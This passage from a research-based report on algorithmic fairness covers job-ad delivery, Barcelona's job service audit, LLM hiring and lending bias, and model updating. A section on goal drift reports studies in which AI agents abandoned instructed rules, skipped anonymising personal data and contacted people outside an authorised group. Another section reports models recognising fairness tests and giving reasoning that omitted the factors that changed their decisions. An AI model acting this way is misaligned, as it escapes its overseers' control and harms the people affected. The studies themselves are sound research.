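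This comparison is weakened because the economists deliberately made their résumés about equally appealing, so differences in ability could hardly have caused repeated rejections in their data. Real applicants to pymetrics employers differ in ability. The experiment therefore shows that independence is a realistic baseline for near-identical candidates, but it doesn't show this for ordinary ones.

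A simulation provides better evidence that the rejected people were not simply unsuitable for any job. At the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants on many of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. Some of those jobs might be in the wrong country or profession, so the researchers also limited each person to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of complete rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

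Repeated rejection is hard to describe as a gap between an institution and its values. An employer that promises to hire on merit hasn't promised that its mistakes will differ from its competitors' mistakes. Each employer also sees only its own applicants, so even the most careful audit of any one of the 156 employers could not have found the pattern.

### People who never see the job

An impact ratio for a screening tool covers only people who applied, but algorithms also influence who finds out about a job. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a field test of an online advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser explicitly intended the ad to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it.

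The cause was the price of advertising to women. Advertisers compete to reach young women in particular, so each view by a woman costs more, and software that seeks the most views for the money will show an advertisement to more men. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said that women cost more to reach because they make more household purchasing decisions. The Facebook part of the test covered 191 countries, and Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on other large advertising platforms.

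Suppose an employer has $100 to spend on a job advertisement, and each view costs 4 cents for a man and 5 cents for a woman. The software could buy 2,500 views by men and none by women, or about 1,111 views by each, for a total of 2,222. Software that maximizes only the number of views will choose the first option because it yields 278 more. Real prices vary from one person to the next, so the actual difference between men and women is less extreme.

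This mechanism does not require prejudice or biased records. The advertiser had a clear value, but the software's objective did not include it. *Algorithm-Based Advertising*, a later article by Lambrecht and Tucker, suggests running separate campaigns for men and women, so that the budget would reflect the value. The imbalance also depends on what other advertisers are willing to pay, so it could grow or shrink even if the employer and the software changed nothing.

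### Barcelona's public job service

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, helps employers fill vacancies from a database of job seekers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited this process from September 2017 to September 2022, using about 497,000 records that each paired a candidate with a vacancy. The audit covered seven stages:

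1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst uses these to search TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a selection of profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and chooses.

The agency knew little about its own process. TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, what weight it gave each factor or whether it had tested for bias. Its search filters included sex and age, and nobody recorded when analysts used them. The agency also kept no record of the analysts' keywords, the candidates a search left out or the reasons for rejecting anyone.

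Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The hiring figures may be incomplete because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit confined to overall rates, like those New York City requires, would have found nothing wrong. Shortlisting rates looked different once she separated the vacancies by pay and hours.

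| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse when competing for other jobs. Analysts and the platform also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average than those matched with men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, by about €2,000 in technology, so differences in the sectors where women and men look for work do not fully explain the gap. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched with vacancies but 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their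 share rose by 4.9 percentage points from matching to shortlisting.

Some of the most striking results are the least certain. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force but were absent from the data. The process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the records. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.5 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for men, but the data included only 285 records for them. Candidates from outside Spain also did much worse than Spaniards, but the audit had no information on candidates' language proficiency.

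The audit can't show that the agency treated equally qualified men and women differently, because the records contain nothing on skills, qualifications or work experience. Nearly a quarter also lack the candidate's sex. Galdón-Clavell says the results show different outcomes and possible risks, but not their cause. The mix of candidates, the platform's ranking and the analysts' judgement could each have contributed, and their effects can't be separated using these data. The audit is therefore useful for judging whether the whole service met a standard of equality, but much less useful for judging its algorithm.

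### A gap that narrowed

Unusually, the Barcelona records cover five years of one service's decisions. The gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 points by 2022. If equality between men and women is the standard, the process drifted towards it. Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or of any deliberate effort to narrow the gap.

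The shortlisting rate also fell for everyone, from about 18 percent to about 9 percent. She suggests that applications may have grown faster than vacancies, and warns that the smaller gap might reflect this competition more than a gain in fairness. If the rates for men and women both halve, the gap between them also halves, even if women's chances relative to men's stay the same.

That arithmetic would have reduced the gap only to about 3.25 points. If there were equal numbers of men and women, and men had the higher rate in both years, the rates for men and women would have been roughly 21 and 15 percent in 2017, and 9.7 and 8.4 percent in 2022. The impact ratio would then have risen from about 0.69 to 0.87. So women's relative position probably improved, though the 2017 figure covers only the last four months of the year.

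The ratio could improve even if no one began to treat women more equally. If all the vacancies were full-time at first and half were part-time later, then at the audit's rates for the whole period, the difference between men and women would fall from 2.9 points to 1.2 and the ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.89, with no change in how the analysts or the platform handled either kind of job. TalentClue might also have changed its ranking during those five years, and Barcelona Activa would have had little way of finding out.

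## What if a general-purpose language model decides?

The lending and hiring models described so far each had a target that somebody chose, even if it was a poor one. A large language model can make decisions without one. It is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions. An employer can give it a résumé and a short written instruction, called a prompt, and get a decision in seconds without gathering records of past employees.

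In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested models with a prompt of this kind. It told the model to act as an HR hiring manager, supplied a job posting and a candidate's details, and asked for one word, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate. It didn't explain what makes a good hire. Unlike the hospital whose software predicted cost, an employer using this prompt would have no label to identify and replace, because the model's standards would come from the developer's training.

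### Where a model gets its standards

Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on example questions and answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how this changes the opinions a model expresses. They fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two public datasets and asked it questions about immigration. Training on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on a synthetic dataset, designed to teach general instruction-following, barely changed that probability but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. A later training stage, which rewards the answers people prefer, usually had little effect.

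These were opinions in conversation, not decisions about applicants. Still, they show that a developer can unintentionally give a model values through its choice of examples. An institution that rents the model has no part in that choice and may not know what the examples were.

### Mortgage experiments

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black or white) with three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with below-average credit scores, around 654, the gaps were 13.3 and 0.47 points.

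The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A real lender's model wouldn't normally receive the applicant's race, but the disparities also appeared when the only clue to race was a name or a city.

Higher risk doesn't seem to justify the penalty. In a separate set of approved mortgages, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, which wasn't true of the personal loans that Coots and colleagues studied. The model suggested similar interest rates for borrowers with similar credit risk when the prompt left out race, but suggested higher rates for Black borrowers when the prompt included it.

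Bowen and colleagues then added one sentence to each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision". The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found the remedy less reliable. The study used 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. A second version of each application moved the applicant to a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The table shows how many percentage points higher the refusal rate was, on average, for the original neighbourhood.

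| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Reminding the Qwen model of the law against credit discrimination raised its gap to 6.8 points. A fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in refusals, but the reasons it gave for them differed by neighbourhood. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3 percent of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7 percent of the White-neighbourhood versions. An applicant can't do much to correct a problem described as "Other", and an audit of approval rates would not have shown the difference.

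Several features of the two experiments could explain the conflict. Bowen and colleagues put the instruction inside each question, while Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, a background instruction at the start. Agarwal and colleagues also used a text format that most of their models had not seen in training. They acknowledge that this may have changed how strongly the models responded. Their models were also much smaller than those most lenders would use, and their prompts included no credit scores, which may have made the neighbourhood more influential.

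### Why résumé tests disagree

Gao and colleagues compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in whether their names were typically Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results were weak. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

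The researchers suggest that developers changed their training methods between 2023 and 2024. Bhatia and colleagues' findings make this plausible, but only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, and Gao and colleagues didn't examine how developers trained them. Whatever the cause, an employer that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini and kept the same prompt would have gone from favouring White names to slightly favouring Black ones without deciding to do either.

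The direction of a model's bias can also change from one experiment to another. Of the models Gao and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names the most, yet in the mortgage experiment it had the largest gap against applicants from minority neighbourhoods. The two experiments differed in the decision, the signal of race and the mix of applicants, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered most.

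Adding details about the employer can be enough to make a language model favour candidates by race or sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple résumé tests in which instructions against bias worked well. They then kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the models and settings, the bias consistently favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points.

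Asking the three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. They used an older Claude model for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. One possible reason is that a small preference matters more when more applicants are close to the pass mark. Suppose a model in effect adds half a point to one group's scores on a ten-point scale. With a pass mark of 3, this changes the decision for members of the group who score between 2.5 and 3, perhaps 4 percent of them. With a pass mark of 7, it changes the decision for those who score between 6.5 and 7, perhaps 15 percent. This might also help explain why Bowen and colleagues found larger gaps among riskier borrowers, but it doesn't explain why the direction of the gap varies.

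The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either.

They had more success changing the models internally. They found a direction associated with race or sex from the average difference in a model's internal activity between texts about different groups. They then moved the activity for every application to the midpoint along that direction, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points in the open models they tested. An employer that can only send prompts to a developer's model can't do this itself.

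The wording of a job advertisement may matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while coded language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. But when Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text, the gaps stayed about the same. The results may differ partly because the first study gave the models explicit demographic labels, while the second used names and other cues.

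Results can also differ between two decisions about the same person. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by about 1 to 3 percent. Some of the gap arose because the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they used the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer's software could therefore invite more women to interviews and suggest lower pay for them.

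### What current models do

The most careful recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no clear demographic bias. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, accepted or ranked people in hiring, lending and medical triage, with names as the only signal of race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

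They also found a problem with the usual way of testing. When they showed a model four copies of one profile under different names, it ranked all four equally every time, as it did when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked in a separate session what such requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. These ties are therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, whose qualifications differ.

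In a disguised version, the researchers varied the candidates' quality and gave each race its share of strong and weak profiles. They again found no racial effect, but the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places. This advantage could look like racial bias in an audit that always listed White candidates first. For hiring, another experiment ruled out a penalty as large as the one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage tests weren't precise enough to rule one out. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without a company description, so their result doesn't show that the context effects Karvonen and Marks found have disappeared.

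A model can treat names equally and still fail to select on merit. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested selection on merit in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Records of who would have done the job well are usually missing, so the researchers used real job descriptions to create pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96 percent of pairs, but many models did so less than 95 percent of the time. These are easy cases, since real candidates usually have different strengths. When the two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one even though the prompt allowed them not to choose.

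### A preference for machine-written text

Applicants use language models too, which may affect who is selected. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that models choosing between two descriptions of the same product or academic paper usually picked the one written by a language model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common and had several models write their own versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Telling the evaluating model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced this preference by 17 to 63 percent.

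Models may favour model-written text in general, not just their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data behind *AI-AI Bias*, in which the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them. For products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8 percent of the time, and another model's text over the human text 77.5 percent. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, though the data can't rule out an advantage of up to about 4 points. Xu and colleagues got mixed results when models compared résumés they had written with another model's. If models share a taste for model-written text, most of the disadvantage falls on people who write for themselves, and applicants don't need to guess which model an employer uses.

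The choice of writing tool can still make some difference. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured model's letters gained an average of 0.45 points. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. Letters from two small models that an applicant could run free on a laptop did worst in both cases. In the most harmful pairing of writing tools, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the tool alone. The effect is modest, but an employer that promises to hire on merit presumably doesn't want to favour applicants who pay for writing software.

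### When agents abandon their instructions

A model that receives each résumé in a separate request has no memory of the previous ones. An institution might instead use an agent, a model that carries out a long series of steps with access to the earlier ones. Researchers call it "goal drift" when an agent departs from its instructions during such a run. This differs from a change in an institution's decisions over months or years, because each new run starts afresh.

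In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in sequence and a rule to follow throughout. One rule favoured speed over security by forbidding repeated checks of a user's login, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini obeyed this rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule instead favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model drifted little.

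The researchers conclude that agents abandon a rule more readily when it opposes a value the model holds strongly, such as security or privacy. But the other two models, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke the speed rule. Grok also sometimes broke a rule that required it to anonymise personal data before exporting it, after comments urged it to skip that step.

These were small software projects with somewhat artificial rules, so applying the result to lending or hiring is an inference. For example, a lender might tell an agent to consider only income and debts, but give it files that also contain letters about illness or divorce. If training had given the model a strong preference for compassion, the agent might follow the rule less closely as it read more letters. That would not necessarily move decisions away from the lender's values, because the written rule might contradict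 what the lender has publicly promised.

A model can also continue mistakes made earlier in a run. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then sent them messages urging them to reduce emissions. The newer models kept to the goal for all 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. The researchers also simulated an emergency room where agents were told to put insured patients first. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect of taking over a run depends heavily on the setting.

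Giving an agent a vague purpose seems to make such departures more likely. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an agent that selected people from a database and contacted them, while it received messages pressing it to reach more people. With a specified purpose, the agent contacted people outside the authorised group in 4 of 15 runs. With a vague purpose, it did so in 13 of 15, although the model, data, pressure and legal obligations were the same. Even with the specified purpose, it searched for people outside the group in every run.

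### How little is known about real use

All these results come from laboratory tests. The researchers wrote the prompts, and no applicant gained or lost a job or a loan. Real systems may include other software, different instructions and a person who reviews the advice, any of which could narrow or widen a gap.

It isn't clear how many institutions use general-purpose models this way. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use them for hiring without adapting them, but say there are no reliable statistics because of business secrecy. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use unmodified models directly for mortgage underwriting, and chose the task because it makes a good test.

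Lawsuits may make more evidence public. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

Companies have published little about their own systems. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit method developed mainly at the Indian arm of ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. Language models write résumés that match except for details such as sex, age or disability, and the method tests whether those details change a candidate's rank. The researchers demonstrated it on 100 invented candidates for five jobs, not on the company's real applicants, and used a ranking model similar to those in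 commercial software.

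## Does the gap widen after deployment?

Nearly every gap described so far was measured only once. Barcelona Activa's records were an exception, where the gap between men and women narrowed. A gap can change after deployment because the world changes while the model stays the same, or because the institution updates the model. The system's decisions may also change which outcomes the institution sees, how well people are doing, or how they present themselves when they apply.

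### When prices move and the assessments don't

Institutions can keep the same model for a long time. Liu points out that US mortgage lenders had to use credit-score models from the early 2000s until a regulator approved replacements in 2022. Liu's study of property tax in Cook County, Illinois, is the clearest measurement of what can happen while a model stays in use.

The county's assessor estimates what each home is worth, and the owner's tax bill is proportional to that estimate. Homes of equal market value should therefore get equal assessments. Until 2018, the assessor used a separate linear formula for each township, then adjusted the results by hand without documenting the changes. A formula fitted to a whole township pulls its estimates towards the middle, so it tends to value cheap homes too high and expensive ones too low. In 2021, the office began using a machine learning model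 with much more detailed information about location.

Liu divided each home's assessed value, A, by its sale price, P, and estimated how the ratio varies with price:

ln(A/P) = constant + β ln(P)

The slope, β, would be zero if the county assessed cheap and expensive homes at the same fraction of their price. With a slope of −0.46, doubling the price multiplies that fraction by 2^−0.46, or about 0.73. If the county assesses a $200,000 home at $200,000, it will assess a $400,000 home at about $291,000. The owner of the $400,000 home will pay about 1.45 times as much tax as the other owner, rather than twice as much. With a slope of −0.38, the county would assess the $400,000 home at about $307,000.

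Part of a negative slope comes from sale prices that don't match what homes are worth. If an owner in a hurry sells a $300,000 home for $270,000, a correct assessment looks 11 percent too high and the home looks cheaper than it is. Changes in the slope are therefore better evidence than its level.

The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, and each area keeps its new values for three years. The county therefore first used the new model in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu used this timetable for a difference-in-differences comparison. He took the change in Chicago's slope and subtracted the change over the same months in areas that still had their old values. The subtraction removes any flattening that the pandemic housing market caused everywhere. The method assumes that without the new model, Chicago's slope would have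 changed by the same amount as the slopes in those areas.

| Area and year of the new model | Slope before | Effect of the new model on the slope | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.22 | 40.0%, 28.0% |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | −0.22 | +0.03 to +0.05, possibly chance | 17.1%, 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.39 | About zero | 26.7%, 26.7% |

In Chicago, about half of the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes disappeared immediately, and the improvement lasted for the two years Liu followed it. It saved the owner of a $200,000 home up to about $660 a year in tax. The study covers 176,567 sales but only three areas, so the result is less certain than you might expect from the number of sales. The 2021 model also included a step designed to stop the over-assessment of cheaper homes. When Chicago's 2024 reassessment dropped that step, about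 70% of the improvement remained.

The southern suburbs started out as badly as Chicago, with a slope of −0.46 in 2017. The slope shrank to −0.38 while the 2017 assessments were still in force. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

Suppose the county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $400,000. The ratios of assessed value to price are 1.2 and 0.8, so the cheaper home's ratio is 1.5 times the other's. Now suppose prices change but the assessments don't. If the cheaper home's price rises by 50 percent and the expensive home's by 10 percent, the ratios become 0.80 and 0.73, and the cheaper home's is only 1.1 times the other's. If the expensive home's price rises by 50 percent and the cheaper home's by 10 percent, the cheaper home's ratio becomes more than twice the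 other's.

By the time the assessor introduced the new model in the south, there was less to correct, because the cheap neighbourhoods were no longer over-assessed relative to the expensive ones. Most of the remaining slope came from differences between homes in the same neighbourhood, which are harder to predict. Prices in the cheap neighbourhoods had also risen by 24 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2022, but rose by only 4 percent in 2023. The assessor had trained the model on the boom years, so its new values were too high in the neighbourhoods that had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, the same kind of model valued homes there too low, which helped the owners of cheap homes.

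A falling market can widen the gap. Liu cites a 2017 study of Detroit by Hodge and colleagues, where assessments became much harsher on cheaper homes as prices fell faster than assessments did. Liu suggests that assessors could use sales records to track the ratio of assessed value to sale price, and order a full audit whenever the ratios in cheap and expensive areas diverge. Liu doesn't test whether this would work better than annual audits.

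### Updates that repair the average

Institutions usually update a model that has become less accurate, but an update can restore average performance without helping every group. Suppose a hospital treats 900 men and 100 women, and its model has started to overestimate the men's risk of a complication by 2 percentage points but is still right about the women's. On average, the model overestimates risk by 1.8 points. If the hospital subtracts 1.8 points from every prediction, the average error falls to zero and the men's error falls to 0.2 points, but the model now underestimates the women's risk by 1.8 points.

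*Emerging algorithmic bias* tested the effect of updating models, using data from 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Davis and colleagues built models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged, while software monitored another and recalibrated it whenever its predictions across all patients differed too much from the actual outcomes. The software recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

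The models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, and without updates this gap grew for all three outcomes. Updating returned the gap almost to its original size for readmission, limited its growth for mortality and had little effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved the predictions for both groups but didn't close the gap that had opened. In the readmission model, racial gaps stayed about the same even as overall performance got worse.

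A gap can narrow because a model gets worse for one group. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, so the gap between them shrank. Updating then improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a wider gap than in the model without updates. Judged by this gap alone, the model without updates would seem better, although it served patients worse. Its accuracy gap grew over the same period, so the direction of drift depended on the measure.

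The test was retrospective and no hospital used these models to treat the patients, so Davis and colleagues could not observe whether wider gaps would have led to worse care. Only 9 percent of the operations were on women. The researchers also did not correct for the many comparisons they made, though they set a stricter threshold for significance than usual.

The choice of training data also matters. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites research by Bilionis and colleagues in which retraining on all past data produced a different pattern of fairness over time than retraining on only the latest batch.

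An update can also leave a gap unchanged. US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Prisoners in its two lower-risk categories can earn up to 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, compared with 10 for the rest. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covered 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. It found that the tool overestimated the general risk of reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people. Earlier reviews had found the same problem in people released earlier and in a previous version of the tool, and the new version "neither exacerbated nor solved" it. The Justice Department had some success by moving the boundaries between risk categories instead. The reviewers calculated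 these scores from old records, so their results describe how the tool would have scored people, not how prisons treated them.

### Refused applicants and missing evidence

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, which is known as the selective labels problem. If it keeps retraining its model on its own loans, it may never discover that the model is rejecting people who would have repaid. Hospitals have less of this problem because they usually learn how their patients fare, whatever the model predicted.

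The earlier bank gains $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on each default, so it approves anyone with an estimated risk of default below 10 percent. Suppose it has lent to only 20 people with no credit history and 20 who are self-employed, and by chance the results are misleading about both groups' risk. Each year, 200 people from each group apply.

| | No credit history | Self-employed |
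|---|---|---|
| True risk of default | 6% | 14% |
| Defaults among the 20 past loans | 3 | 1 |
| Bank's estimate in year 1 | 15% | 5% |
| Decision in year 1 | Refuses all 200 | Approves all 200 |
| New defaults on record | None, because there are no loans | About 28 |
| Bank's estimate in year 2 | 15% | 13.2% |
| Decision in year 2 | Refuses all 200 | Refuses all 200 |

The bank corrects its mistake about the self-employed within a year, because the mistake led to 200 loans it could learn from. Its mistake about people with no credit history stops it from lending to them, so the estimate stays at 15 percent however often the bank retrains the model.

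A trial would solve the problem. If the bank lent to 100 people with no credit history, about 6 would default. Its estimate of their default risk would then fall from 15 percent to 7.5 percent (9 out of 120), and it would start approving them. But while its estimate is 15 percent, the bank expects to lose $500 on each trial loan, or $50,000 in total, even though it would actually earn about $40,000.

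Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this persistent exclusion "censoring". In one simulation, the starting data omitted everyone in one group who would have repaid. Despite repeated retraining, the system never approved anyone from that group, which made up 15 percent of the population. On the data it had collected, the system's AUC was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that started with representative data. On the whole population, its AUC was 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other system. A lender that checked only its own records would have thought the worse system was better. In another simulation, changing the approval criteria once, in the first round, was enough to exclude a group from every later round.

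In the worked example, the bank wrongly refuses the same number of people every year, so the gap persists without growing. It would grow if more people without a credit history applied, or if the true risk of a refused group fell and the bank had no way of noticing.

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Ensign and colleagues on a feedback loop in policing, in which sending more police to an area leads to more recorded incidents there and so to more police. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other, and each new patrol records one offence. If police allocate patrols in proportion to the records, the first neighbourhood's share of recorded crime stays at 60 percent on average. If they send every patrol to whichever neighbourhood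 has more records, its share reaches 80 percent after 100 patrols. The second rule optimises harder for recorded crime, and so widens the gap between the recorded and actual shares of crime.

### When a loan changes the borrower

A loan can also change how risky someone is. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (a different Liu from the one who studied Cook County), model this with a credit score that rises after repayment and falls after a default. If ρ is a borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change in the score is

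Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the loss, a negative number, from defaulting.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. Borrowers then gain on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank lends only to people whose chance is at least 90 percent, so it refuses many people between those two thresholds whose scores would also rise on average if they got loans.

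Now suppose the bank has to approve a disadvantaged group at the same rate as everyone else. If this means lending to 50 more people who each have an 80 percent chance of repaying, their scores will rise by 30 points on average. If it also has to lend to another 50 who each have only a 50 percent chance, the second group's scores will fall by 37.5 points on average, and the average score of all 100 new borrowers will fall slightly.

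Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal approval rates across groups, either for all applicants or only for those who would repay, can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average, but one group can still fall behind another. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay, the bank approves 90 in one and 60 in the other, and each repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points. Average scores among these people rise by 67.5 points in the first group and 45 in the second, so a new gap of 22.5 points opens between people who were equally reliable.

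The researchers modelled only one round of lending. They thought it plausible that over longer periods, economic conditions would affect people's scores more than the bank's decisions would.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates automated decisions over many rounds. One simulated lending system gradually came to violate a requirement of equal approval rates across groups. In the paper's scenario, borrowers in one group default more often, which lowers their credit scores. Rejected applicants apply elsewhere, which lowers their scores too. Lower scores then lead to more rejections. The tool repeats the simulation under many assumptions to find which ones affect fairness most, so a single run shows a possible outcome rather than a forecast.

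Loans can also improve later outcomes for both borrowers and lenders. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note that lending to someone just below a bank's break-even point costs the bank very little, and that the bank may recover this cost if repaying makes the person a better risk next time. They prove that when this improvement is large enough, a policy that gives fairness more weight can be better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group. In tests that combined US credit-score data for Black and White consumers with assumed effects of repayment and default, policies that gave fairness very little weight were worse for both after one round.

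They also found that a lender may appear to gain while its applicants lose. Models have trouble predicting whether borrowers will repay when they are about as likely to repay as not. Once such a borrower defaults and their score collapses, the model can correctly refuse them, so a lender that judges its model by accuracy sees an improvement because the borrower is worse off.

### When applicants learn the score

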